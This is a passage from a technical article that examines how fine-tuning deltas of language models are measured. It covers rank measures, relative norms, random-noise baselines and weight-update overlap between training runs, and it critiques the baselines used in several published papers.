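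In nine of the twelve pairs for which he computed the floor, 91% to 100% of the directions exceeded it. The three exceptions had the smallest deltas:

| Delta | Size relative to the weights | Entries exactly zero | Threshold count | Directions above the rounding floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 1.2% | 14% | 97% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 39% | 91% | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.3% | 52% | 92% | 3% |

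Each attention and feed-forward matrix in OLMo 2 1B has at most 2,048 directions. Reinforcement learning changed about 1,900 of them, according to the threshold count. Only about 60 of these changes are larger than rounding alone could produce. The rest may also contain effects of training, but this measurement cannot detect them.

The simulation probably overstates the rounding error. If fine-tuning started from the stored bf16 weights, only the second checkpoint has a rounding error. And when a weight barely moves, both checkpoints store the same number, so the difference is exactly zero, but the simulation still gives it a random error. A direction below the floor may therefore still be real. The stable rank is much less sensitive to rounding, which mostly adds small singular values. Even so, Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from the very low stable ranks of the two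 OLMo deltas, since they reflect a few real directions on top of rounding noise.

### Published rank figures

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) made an influential early claim that fine-tuning deltas have high rank. Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained all weights of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and found that capturing 90% of a delta's energy took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA adapter has. The delta of one 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix took about 2,000 directions. A Gaussian matrix of that shape takes about 2,090, so by this measure the delta is hardly distinguishable from noise.

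Biderman and colleagues wrote that there was "nothing extraordinary" about the spectra of their fine-tuned weights, because adding weak Gaussian noise to a weight matrix gives similar spectra. However, the weight matrix in their demonstration was itself a 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrix instead of a pretrained one. The demonstration shows that a small amount of noise hardly changes the spectrum of a larger noise matrix, but not that a real delta lacks strong directions. The energy rank would not reveal a few such directions. In the synthetic example above, eight directions holding a fifth of the energy lower it by only four percentage points.

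They found that deltas of feed-forward matrices had higher energy ranks than those of attention matrices. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward matrices are 4,096 × 11,008 and the attention matrices are square. Because of these shapes, noise would have an energy rank of 71% in the feed-forward matrices and 51% in the attention matrices. Some or all of the difference they found could therefore exist even if training affected both in the same way.

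In discussing what the high rank means for LoRA, Biderman and colleagues noted that full fine-tuning may find high-rank solutions even where low-rank ones exist, and that reconstructing a delta may take more directions than performing the task. They measured spectra only for continued pretraining on code, and said that instruction tuning might give lower ranks. In their instruction-tuning experiments on code, LoRA with rank 256 scored 0.498 on a programming benchmark, and full fine-tuning scored 0.497.

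Mukherjee and colleagues reported that the deltas of four models trained with reinforcement learning or preference methods had average ranks between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. They concluded that the updates "span almost the full subspaces" available to the matrices. They did not report the tolerance below which they treated a singular value as zero, or the rank of a random matrix for comparison. Common software sets this tolerance to the largest singular value multiplied by the matrix's larger dimension and the floating-point precision. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in fp32, that is about 0.05% of the largest singular value. With that setting, the rank of Gaussian noise would be above 99.9% of the maximum. The rank of the synthetic delta, which has a fifth of its energy in eight directions, would be about 99.6%, near the middle of the range they reported.

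Scattered changes would also be expected to produce near-full rank. In the Tulu 8B model trained with DPO, about 19% of the entries changed, an average of roughly 760 per row in a 4,096-wide matrix. If these were at random positions with random values, the delta would almost certainly have full rank. Near-full rank does rule out changes confined to a few rows, a few columns or a small subspace. But it doesn't show whether the directions were about equally strong or a few dominated, and with bf16 checkpoints some of the weakest directions may come from rounding.

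A low energy rank can still be strong evidence of concentration. In the single-fact edits in *Behemoth*, fewer than 40 of 256 directions held 95% of the energy, whereas square Gaussian matrices would need about 156. The measure alone can't explain such a large gap, though the small amount of training text also limits the rank of each gradient. Even so, *Behemoth* concludes that the measured rank was not a helpful guide for choosing a LoRA rank. At rank 32, overriding the fact completely generally required training several blocks of the network, while at rank 64 or more, one block was enough.

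| Work | Measure | Published value | Square Gaussian matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Energy rank at 90% | About 2,000 of 4,096 | About 2,090 of 4,096 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Rank, tolerance not stated | 99.2–99.8% | Above 99.9% at the usual default |
| *Behemoth* | Energy rank at 95% | Under 40 of 256 | About 156 of 256 |

Some claims about low-rank changes are based on the full weight matrices instead of the delta. In *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and found that the largest singular values of the weights grew while the others hardly changed. They inferred that training adds knowledge in a low-dimensional subspace, but did not check how a random delta of the same size would change those singular values.

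### Limits of the noise baseline

A delta that scores far below noise is not random, but very few trained matrices look random by these measures. The pretrained weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B have a stable rank of 0.178, less than half the noise value. Staats and colleagues found similar departures from randomness in the pretrained weights of Bert, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three, query matrices had many singular values beyond the edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law, while attention output matrices followed that law more closely.

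A meaningless subtraction can also produce a matrix with a lower rank than a random matrix. The difference between the two unrelated OLMo 2 1B checkpoints had a stable rank about as far below that of a random matrix as the true SFT delta did.

The way training works may explain why deltas are often concentrated. A linear layer's gradient is a sum of one term per input, so if the inputs share a few strong directions, the gradients will tend to share them too, whatever the model is learning from the text. Staats and colleagues provide related evidence from pretrained weights. They compared the input directions of each matrix with the main directions in which its inputs varied. The two matched well for singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur edges and much less for those inside. Altaf mentions that the approximately low-rank gradients of linear layers could explain why deltas are concentrated,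 but did not test this.

High threshold counts are just as common. According to *SETOL* (2025), a theory of how networks learn that draws on random matrix theory, well-trained non-square weight matrices should have full rank. So a typical delta will have a high threshold count and a low stable rank, and neither is informative about instruction tuning in particular.

The pretrained weights are a stricter baseline than noise. On average, Altaf's SFT deltas were more concentrated than the weights they were added to, with stable ranks of 0.097 against 0.178 for Qwen and 0.025 against 0.140 for SmolLM2. But in Qwen's down projections, the last step of each feed-forward block, the delta's stable rank was slightly higher than the weights', at 0.139 against 0.135. Testing whether the concentration has anything to do with the instruction data requires control fine-tunes on other text.

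A dense Gaussian matrix is also the wrong baseline for a very sparse delta. The 26% effective rank of the SGD deltas in *Do We Need Adam?* would look highly structured beside a dense matrix, but scattering equally few entries at random over a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would give a rank of only about 30%. About two thirds of the rows would be empty, and some of the others would have their only entry in the same column. A fair baseline for a real sparse delta is its rank after its entries are shuffled to random positions within each matrix. Shuffling preserves the number of zeros and the sizes of the changes, so any difference in rank must come from where the changes are.

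## Judging the size of a delta against the size of the weights

All five rank measures in the previous section ignore scale. A delta and a copy of it a hundred times smaller get the same score. The usual measure of scale is the relative norm:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

Two deltas with the same relative norm can have very different effects on the model. Many released fine-tunes have a relative norm of a few percent, but this does not mean that the model changed by a few percent.

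### Equal norms, unequal effects

Let W be a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation 0.02. Its Frobenius norm is 0.02 × 4,096, or 81.9. W turns a typical input of length one into an output of length 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.28. A delta with a relative norm of 1% has a Frobenius norm of 0.82.

If this delta is also Gaussian, its entries have a standard deviation of 0.0002, and it changes a typical output by a vector of length 0.0128, which is 1% of the output's length of 1.28. Even for the input it affects most, the output changes by only about 2%.

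Now suppose the delta puts its whole norm into one direction, so that ΔW = 0.82 · uvᵀ. For an input along v, the output changes by 0.82, or 64% of its typical length. For an input at right angles to v, it doesn't change at all. The same formula covers both cases:

$$\frac{\text{largest change}}{\text{typical output}} \approx \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{\text{stable rank of } \Delta W}}$$

where n is the number of columns. The Gaussian delta has a stable rank of 1,024, which gives 2%, and the rank-one delta has a stable rank of 1, which gives 64%.

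Over random input directions, the root-mean-square change is 1% for both deltas, because the mean of ‖ΔWx‖² depends only on the Frobenius norm. The relative norm therefore predicts the effect on random inputs well, but a language model's inputs are not random. Each layer's gradient combines the training inputs, so a plain gradient step changes the output most for inputs that resemble them. Adam weakens this alignment but doesn't remove it. For example, for a single token whose input has Gaussian entries, taking the signs of the gradient's entries leaves a cosine of about 0.8 between the step's input direction and the token's input.

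The 64% is still an extreme case. Staats and colleagues found that trained weight matrices also respond strongly to common input directions. The original output Wx is therefore often longer than it would be if W were Gaussian. Anyone with both checkpoints can measure the effect directly by running text through the original model and recording ‖ΔWx‖/‖Wx‖ at each layer.

### Measured relative norms

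Altaf measured the relative norm of thirteen released deltas:

| Delta | Relative norm |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 1.2% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B instruct | 6.2% |
| SmolLM2-360M instruct | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B instruct | 7.8% |
| SmolLM2-135M instruct | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.7% |
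| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% |

*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) measured 29 more deltas, in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The relative norm was 0.6% to 29% for SFT and 0.03% to 0.7% for preference or reinforcement learning after SFT. For reinforcement learning directly from a base model, it was between 0.1% and 0.5% in four runs on mathematics and about 8% in two other runs.

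The four small deltas are direct evidence against judging a delta's effect by its size. Each had a norm at most 0.5% of that of the weights, yet raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by at least one point.

The two runs near 8% may have been compared with the wrong parent model. Qi and colleagues list the base model for one of them as Qwen3-14B, which is the name of Qwen's instruct release, while the pretrained model is called Qwen3-14B-Base. They also measured an SFT delta from the same starting point, and it had nearly the same size and direction as the reinforcement learning delta. They interpret this as evidence that data and compute matter more than the algorithm. But if both runs started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were compared with Qwen3-14B, both deltas would contain the reverse of Qwen's post-training and would match for that reason. The other run is a web research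 agent compared with Qwen3-8B-Base. Its relative norm of 8.1% is close to the 8.4% that Altaf found for Qwen's post-training of that model, so its developers may have started from the instruct release. Computing the cosine with both Qwen releases would test this.

### The argument from the effective rank of W

In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argued that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the effective rank of the full weight matrices. They compared seven pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with up to 30 billion weights. In one key matrix of Qwen3-14B, the effective rank was 935 both before and after post-training, and the two values were similarly close in every model and layer they tested. On average, the effective rank was about 85% of the maximum.

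Wu and colleagues interpret effective rank as the number of dimensions a matrix uses. Since this number stayed the same, they infer that post-training mostly preserves the singular subspaces of the weights and applies linear transformations among them. They conclude from this that the model retains its pretraining knowledge and that post-training is superficial. They also use the idea to design an edit that shrinks the weakest directions of the delta.

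An unchanged effective rank does not imply unchanged subspaces, because effective rank depends only on the singular values, not on the singular vectors. Multiplying W by a random rotation preserves every singular value, and therefore the effective rank, but the outputs then point in unrelated directions. Two independent Gaussian matrices of the same shape also have almost the same effective rank, although their singular vectors are unrelated.

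#### Why measures of W miss a small delta

Adding a delta to W can move each singular value of W by at most the delta's own largest singular value. This is Weyl's inequality, which also gave the rounding floor earlier. In the worked example, the singular values of W range from almost 0 to 2.56, and the largest singular value of the Gaussian delta is 0.0256, so no singular value of W can move by more than 1% of W's largest.

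For the rank-one delta the limit is higher, at 0.82, but a delta with only one direction cannot move many singular values far. The sum of all 4,096 singular values is about 4,450, and it can change by at most 0.82, or 0.02%. Even the largest singular value probably stays where it was, because a rank-one addition unrelated to W produces a separate large singular value only if its own singular value exceeds 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.28 (a standard result of random matrix theory). So a delta that changes some outputs by 64% can leave the singular values of W almost unchanged.

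Weyl's inequality gives only an upper limit. The first-order change in each singular value is

$$\Delta\sigma_i \approx u_i^{\top}\,\Delta W\, v_i$$

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the singular directions of W. Written in those directions, the delta is a table of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, and only the 4,096 on its diagonal appear in this formula. The other 16.8 million describe how the delta connects input directions to output directions that W did not pair with them. For example, take a matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding 0.1 to the 2 raises that singular value by 0.1. Adding 0.1 to both zeros instead changes the singular values only to 2.01 and 0.99.

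Qi and colleagues split real deltas in this way. In 24 of the 25 training stages that improved mathematics scores, removing the diagonal part left the score within 4.3 points of the full model's. The singular values of W and every measure computed from them therefore mostly reflect the part of the delta that contributed least to the improvement.

The argument is weaker for the smallest singular values of W, because a shift of 0.0256 can be large relative to the value itself. About 1.3% of the singular values in the worked example are below 0.0256. They hardly affect the effective rank because they add little to the sum, but they can affect the model. Staats and colleagues report that removing small singular values did much more damage after task-specific fine-tuning than before it. The effective rank could therefore stay the same even if there are changes in a part of the spectrum that fine-tuning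 depends on.

#### Other measures of W

Qi and colleagues computed the cosine between each matrix's sorted singular values before and after training. It was at least 0.9999 for all 29 deltas, including the one with a relative norm of 29%. Their table has no random delta for comparison. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the singular values of two independent Gaussian matrices would also have a cosine of almost 1.

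Stable rank has a similar problem. Qi and colleagues divided the change in the stable rank of W by the stable rank of the delta and got a median ratio close to zero. They concluded that the existing directions of W absorb the delta. But a small delta with relative norm ρ that is orthogonal to W and doesn't change W's largest singular value raises the stable rank of W by a fraction ρ², regardless of the delta's own rank. For the SFT delta of Llama-3-8B, which has a relative norm of 1.9%, the expected increase is 0.04%, the same as the change they measured.

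They interpret the nearly constant spectrum differently from Wu and colleagues. They argue that post-training reorganises how the model uses its pretrained weights, and that the useful changes are in the directions.

### A random delta of equal size

Altaf tested the argument from effective rank by replacing the real delta with a random one. He first reproduced the original observation. The effective rank of the base weights was 84% of the maximum in Qwen3-0.6B and 86% in Qwen3-8B, and post-training changed it by 0.13% and 0.06%. He then replaced the delta of each matrix with Gaussian noise of the same Frobenius norm:

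$$W_{\text{random}} = W + G\,\frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F}{\lVert G\rVert_F}$$

In all seven pairs of base and instruct models, both the real and the random deltas changed the effective rank by at most 0.5%, but the random deltas changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real ones. Post-training therefore differs from noise by this measure, but readers can see the difference only if the result for noise is reported too.

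Next, he ran the altered versions of Qwen3-0.6B on the 1,319 grade-school word problems in the GSM8K test set. He also tried a second kind of random delta, with the same singular values as the real delta but random directions.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base + Gaussian delta, first draw | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Base + Gaussian delta, second draw | 4.8% | – |
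| Base + real singular values, random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct + Gaussian delta | 11.9% | – |

The drops were more than 50 points, with 95% confidence intervals of about three points on either side, so sampling error can't explain them. The damaged base models reached the 256-token limit on 29% to 59% of their answers, compared with 5% for the intact base model. But even among the answers that finished, only 7% to 8% were right, compared with 63% for the intact model. The token limit explains more of the damaged instruct model's losses. That model reached its limit of 512 tokens on 72% of the problems and was right on 28% of the rest, compared with 66% for the intact instruct model.

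The delta with random directions had the same norm as the real delta and the same value on every rank measure in the previous section, since those measures use only the singular values. No combination of norm and rank could therefore distinguish the two, even though the real delta produced a working assistant and the random one ruined the model.

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, would also have been misleading, because on its own it would have made the working assistant look like the most damaged of the three models. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with either kind of random delta. It rose to 50.1 with the real delta because an instruct model is no longer tuned to continue plain web text.

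### What the test establishes

A delta of this size barely changes the effective rank of W, whether it ruins the model or turns it into an assistant. An almost unchanged effective rank is therefore about equally likely whether or not post-training is superficial, and should not count as evidence either way. A large change would be more informative, since a small delta could hardly produce one.

A defender of the original argument could correctly object that noise only damages the model and isn't a deep form of training. Altaf himself writes that the test does not show post-training to be deep. But the original inference still fails, because Weyl's inequality applies to every delta of a given size, including one that taught the model something entirely new.

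The accuracy results come from one model and one task, and Qwen3-0.6B has the largest relative norm of the seven instruct releases. Noise at 1.2%, the size of the Qwen2.5-1.5B delta, would presumably do much less harm. An 8-billion-weight model fine-tuned for reasoning lost 4.3 points when Qi and colleagues removed the diagonal part of the delta, and 15.2 points when they removed a random component of the same norm. But in a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the diagonal part mattered more than a random component.

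Testing whether post-training is superficial requires a measure of what the model can do. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much information is needed to adapt a model to a given level of performance. On the tasks studied, pretraining made strong performance possible, and post-training greatly reduced the information needed to reach it. For SmolLM3, post-training also raised the best scores from 58.4% to 82.8% on mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. The paper notes that the post-training data included training data for both benchmarks, which could explain part of the effect. This evidence supports a version of the superficiality claim without using the singular values of the weights.

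### Random perturbations that help

Random changes to a pretrained model can improve it. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise to the weights of large pretrained models and needed only a reasonable number of random guesses to find versions that did substantially better on a given task. Such improvements were extremely rare around the initial weights of untrained models. The perturbations that helped most on one task hurt performance on others. Gan and Isola turned this into a training method that generates many perturbed copies, keeps the best few and combines their answers by voting.

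This is compatible with Altaf's result. He scored two random draws without selecting them, whereas *Neural Thickets* keeps the best of many. The best draw can improve performance on a task even if the average draw harms it. Noise size and model size may also matter.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) recovered the gains from perturbing all of a model's weights, and in some settings exceeded them, while keeping the weights frozen. It used an ensemble in which each member adds its own random bias to the logits, the scores from which the model picks its next token. Each bias stays fixed while the member writes an answer. According to a first-order analysis in the paper, this works because small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the logits.

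The logits also help explain how a small delta can have a large effect. When the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a tiny shift can reverse a near tie, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from a different word. For a small delta, the shift in a logit z is approximately

$$\Delta z \approx \sum_{ij} \frac{\partial z}{\partial W_{ij}}\,\Delta W_{ij}$$

A delta that lines up with these derivatives shifts the logit √N times as far as a typical random delta of the same norm, where N is the number of weights. For one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that factor is 4,096. Since training follows gradients, a trained delta can affect the chosen behaviour much more than noise of the same size.

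### Running a random-perturbation baseline

1. Draw a Gaussian matrix for each weight matrix and scale it to the norm of that matrix's real delta. Matching only the total norm would put too much noise in some layers and too little in others. Leave the embeddings and normalisation weights alone, as Altaf did, and remember that the real model may have changed them. In Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changed the embeddings by 13%.
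2. Repeat the test with the real singular values and random directions. To get the directions, orthogonalise the columns of two Gaussian matrices. If this version does about as much damage as the Gaussian one, the shape of the spectrum is not what makes the real delta work.
3. Use several draws, and report all of them instead of the best or worst.
4. Add the noise in fp32 and, if the model then runs in bf16, check how much of it survives, especially when the relative norm is well below 1%.
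5. Score each model in a prompt format that suits it, and use the same format for the versions with and without noise. When Altaf added the real delta to Qwen3-0.6B but kept the base model's prompt and embeddings, accuracy was only 19.9%. The model wrote long, chat-style solutions, and 59% of them hit the token limit. Of those that finished, 42% were right. Without the instruct model's score in its own chat format, the real delta might have looked destructive too.
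6. Record the measure under study, such as effective rank, for every version alongside its accuracy. If the measure barely moves while accuracy collapses, it can't support a claim about behaviour.
7. Repeat the test at a half and a quarter of the norm to find where the damage begins. If noise of the real delta's size does no harm, the real delta may still have a large effect, because training chose its direction.

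## Testing whether the same weights change in every run

If fine-tuning trains a subnetwork that the pretrained model already contains, separate runs from that model should change the same weights. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, repeated the published DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B twice, with the training data in different orders. Update sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, was 47.8% and 47.9% in the two runs after rounding to bf16, and 47.9% in the released model. Runs with such similar sparsity can still have changed different weights, so testing the prediction requires comparing their update masks, the sets of positions that changed.

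### Measuring overlap

For two masks A and B, one-sided overlap is the share of A's changes that B also made. Jaccard overlap divides the shared changes by all the positions that changed in at least one run:

$$o_A = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 weights. Run A changes 200 of them, run B changes 400, and both runs change 120 of the same weights. The one-sided overlap is 60% for A (120/200) and 30% for B (120/400), and the Jaccard overlap is 25% (120/480).

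Unrelated runs also overlap. If B had picked its 400 weights uniformly at random, it would have hit about 40% of A's. The uniform baseline for one-sided overlap is therefore the share of weights that the other run changed. For Jaccard overlap between runs that changed shares p and q of the weights, it is

$$J_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{pq}{p+q-pq}$$

which is 15% in this example.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured one-sided overlap in three comparisons. The first two used DPO on the Tulu 3 8B SFT model, changing only the random seed in the first and only the data in the second. In the third, they trained a DPO model from the SFT model behind Eurus-2-7B-PRIME and compared it with the released PRIME model, so the seed, data and algorithm all differed.

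| What differed | Whose changes | Overlap | Uniform baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Either run | 60.5–60.6% | 36.7% |
| Data | Run on Tulu data | 26.7% | 14.6% |
| Data | Run on PRIME data | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | DPO | 59.1% | 23.0% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | PRIME | 33.2% | 12.9% |

They suggested that developers might find part of the subnetwork with an algorithm that needs little compute, such as DPO, and reuse that part when training with one that needs more.

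Zhu and colleagues compared five released RLVR models that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In the 13th block, the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of models was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, against a uniform baseline of 0.37 to 0.47. Averaged over the seven matrices, the overlap was 0.58 and the baseline was 0.43. Two of the five models, NV-ProRL and NV-ProRL-v2, are versions of the same release, so they may not be fully independent.

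Sampling error is negligible in all of these comparisons. A single matrix can have millions of changed entries, so the error on its overlap is only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Almost any departure from the baseline will be statistically significant, so a significant result is informative only if the baseline is the right one.

### Why unrelated runs exceed the uniform baseline

The uniform baseline assumes that every weight is equally likely to change. Rounding breaks this assumption because, in every run, it makes the same small weights more likely to change than larger ones.

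For example, suppose that half of a model's weights are small and change visibly with probability 0.6, while the other half are large and change with probability 0.1. Two runs make these changes independently. Each run changes 35% of the weights, and both runs change

$$\tfrac12(0.6^2) + \tfrac12(0.1^2) = 18.5\%$$

The one-sided overlap is 18.5/35, or 53%, compared with a uniform baseline of 35%. The Jaccard overlap is 0.36, compared with 0.21 under the same baseline.

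In general, if a weight's chance of changing is p and the two runs are independent but otherwise alike, the expected one-sided overlap is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} = \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p}$$

where p̄ is the average of p over all weights. The uniform baseline is only the first term. Anything about the starting model that makes some weights easier to change than others adds to the second. Embedding rows for tokens that appear in neither dataset have the same effect.

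The second term can be very large when the trainer keeps no fp32 master weights. Shiromani found that when Qwen2.5-0.5B is trained this way at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 90% to 91% of its weights are too large for a step of that size to change them. If each of two runs changed a random half of the remaining 10%, their overlap would be 50%, ten times the uniform baseline.

### How much overlap rounding predicts

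The noise formula that predicted sparsity earlier also predicts overlap. It assumes that the starting weights follow a normal distribution with a median magnitude of 0.01, and that every weight in a run takes an independent random walk of the same typical length. Each run's length is the one that reproduces its measured sparsity under the original paper's rule for what counts as zero. The two runs then share only their starting weights.

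| Comparison | Uniform baseline | Noise and rounding | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | 36.7% | 58% | 60.5% |
| Different data, Tulu run | 14.6% | 28% | 26.7% |
| Different data, PRIME-data run | 36.7% | 70% | 67.1% |
| DPO and PRIME, DPO's changes | 23.0% | 55% | 59.1% |
| DPO and PRIME, PRIME's changes | 12.9% | 31% | 33.2% |
| Five RLVR models (Jaccard) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Neither paper reports the third column, which was calculated for this comparison. For the RLVR models, it assumes that each run changed 60% of the weights. All of Mukherjee's overlaps are within about four points of the prediction, and the two between runs on different data are slightly below it. The overlaps are therefore weak evidence of a shared subnetwork, even though they are far above the uniform baseline.

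The calculation also explains why the overlap was 2.6 times the uniform baseline when the seed, data and algorithm all changed, but 1.6 times when only the seed changed. The masks were sparser when all three changed, and sparser masks contain a larger proportion of small weights. If the overlap came from a shared subnetwork, one would expect it to be clearest between nearly identical runs.

A normal distribution approximates the weights reasonably well. Miahi and Belilovsky report that 5% of the weights in Llama-3.2-3B have magnitudes below 0.0011 and 5% above 0.0381. A normal distribution with the same median would put those limits at 0.0011 and 0.0352. The assumption that all weights move equally far is less certain. The runs may still have shared some structure despite the close match, but a claim that they did needs a better baseline.

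### Baselines that match the starting weights

A magnitude-matched baseline uses the actual weights, so it doesn't need the normal approximation or the noise formula:

1. Within each matrix, sort the original weights into bins by magnitude. Use a separate bin for each interval between neighbouring powers of two, where the bf16 spacing is constant, or narrower bins if there are enough weights.
2. In each bin b, count the weights n and find the shares a and c that changed in runs A and B.
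3. Calculate the overlap that the runs would have if they chose their changes independently within each bin:

$$o_A^{\text{matched}} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\,a_b\,c_b}{\sum_b n_b\,a_b}$$

In the example with small and large weights, this gives 53%, the same as the measured overlap, so it accounts for all of that overlap. Calculating it separately for each matrix also prevents differences between layers from being mistaken for overlap in which individual weights change.

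A stricter baseline also preserves the number of changed entries in each row and column. It starts with the real mask of run B and repeatedly swaps entries. Each swap takes two changed entries, at (i, j) and (k, l), where the entries at (i, l) and (k, j) did not change, and marks the first two as unchanged and the other two as changed. Every row and column total stays the same. Preserving the magnitude bins as well means allowing only swaps that keep the number of changes in each bin the same. After many swaps, the mask is random apart from these totals, and its overlap with run A's mask is the baseline.

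If overlap between runs exceeds the magnitude-matched baseline, weight magnitude alone doesn't explain it. If that excess disappears once the row and column totals are fixed too, the runs concentrate their changes in the same rows and columns, but the particular weights they change within them overlap no more than expected by chance. Using only this stricter baseline could hide a real tendency to change certain rows.

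The fp32 comparison suggested earlier avoids rounding. If both runs saved their master weights, one can select the 10% of weights that moved furthest in each run, separately within each magnitude bin. The selections from unrelated runs should overlap by about 10%, so a much higher overlap would be strong evidence of a real bias.

None of these baselines shows whether learning the task requires changing the weights shared across runs. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that RLVR succeeds with many independent random masks, so a mask can recur in every run without being necessary.

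### Zhu's evidence for a bias

Besides reporting overlap, Zhu and colleagues argue that the pretrained weights steer each step away from directions in which the model is very sensitive. Their mathematical bound on the step limits how far the weights can move but doesn't determine which ones move, so their claim about which weights change depends on their experiments.

#### Stripes and stability over time

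A plot of how many of the five runs changed each weight showed bands instead of scattered points. The bands ran along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the attention output matrix. In the usual layout, these rows and columns correspond to dimensions inside attention heads. Masks from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B had similar bands.

Independent noise acting on weights of random size would not produce bands. But if some rows of the pretrained matrix have smaller weights than others, rounding would make those rows change more often in every run. Comparing each row's share of changes with the share expected from its weight magnitudes would test this.

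Within a single run, the rows and columns with the most changes were the same at steps 240, 720 and 1,200, while the total number of changes grew. This rules out a passing effect of early training, but weight magnitude could still explain the pattern, because a row of small weights at step 240 would almost certainly still have small weights at step 1,200.

#### Principal and low-magnitude weights

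Measuring the model's sensitivity directly would have taken too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a proxy. They reconstructed each matrix from only its strongest singular directions and marked the positions with the largest values as principal. They also marked the weights with the smallest original magnitudes. RLVR changed principal weights less often than chance and low-magnitude weights more often. When they removed the low-magnitude weights from the principal set, its overlap with RLVR's changes fell further.

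Rounding predicts the result for low-magnitude weights, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to these weights' low resistance to tiny updates. It also predicts that updates will partly avoid principal weights, since a weight with a large value in the reconstruction is usually large itself. Removing the small weights from the principal set leaves weights that are even harder to change visibly, so rounding predicts a further fall.

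However, many weights that are off the principal directions don't have low magnitude. *GeoRA* (2026) selected 20% of the weights in Qwen3-8B for being off the principal directions and 20% for having low magnitude. The two sets shared 4.55% of all weights, barely more than the 4% expected by chance. This suggests that avoiding principal directions could be a separate effect from avoiding large weights, but the comparison covers only the weights with the smallest principal component. Those with the largest component could still tend to be large. A direct test would compare how much principal and other weights of the same magnitude change.

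This kind of mask can't show the opposite pattern for SFT when almost every weight has changed. One SFT model in Zhu's comparison changed 97.2% of its weights. For any set containing half of the model's weights, between 48.6% and 51.4% of the changed weights must fall in that set, regardless of which weights the training tends to change.

#### Rotating the weights

The most direct experiment altered the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In layer 25, Zhu and colleagues rotated the value matrix within each attention head and applied the matching rotation to the output matrix, so that the two cancelled:

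$$W_V' = W_V R, \qquad W_O' = W_O R, \qquad W_V' W_O'^{\top} = W_V R R^{\top} W_O^{\top} = W_V W_O^{\top}$$

This is the version for a single head, where R is a random orthogonal matrix. In layer 20, they also shuffled the order of the heads. They then trained the altered model and compared its mask with that of an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers, but in the others it stayed about as high as between two ordinary runs.

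The experiment shows that the positions depend on the values of the pretrained weights, since the model behaved the same at the start. It does not separate the weights' geometry from their magnitudes, because rotation changes both. For example, if two weights are 0.03 and 0.001, the second is easier to change in bf16 because the spacing between representable values is sixteen times finer there. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives about 0.022 and −0.021, which have the same spacing, so neither is as easy to change as the 0.001 was. Shuffling the heads moves each weight to a new position together with its magnitude. A mask that depended only on magnitude would therefore also have lost its overlap in both layers.

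Rotation also affects Adam, because Adam scales the update to each entry separately and rotation makes each entry a mixture of the old ones. The largest weight changes could therefore end up in different places, even with fp32 weights.

#### Stability of the singular directions

Zhu and colleagues also found that RLVR rotated the main singular directions of the weights less than SFT did. They cite Wedin's theorem, which limits the rotation of the top k directions:

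$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_2}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}$$

The numerator is the spectral norm of the delta, so a smaller delta has a lower limit regardless of where its changes are. RLVR deltas are usually much smaller than SFT deltas. Showing that RLVR avoids these directions would require comparing deltas of equal norm, or comparing each real delta with a random one scaled to the same norm.

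The bands, the principal weights and the rotation experiment are consistent with a real bias, but none of them holds weight magnitude fixed, so the objection is still open.

### Gradient sensitivity as an explanation

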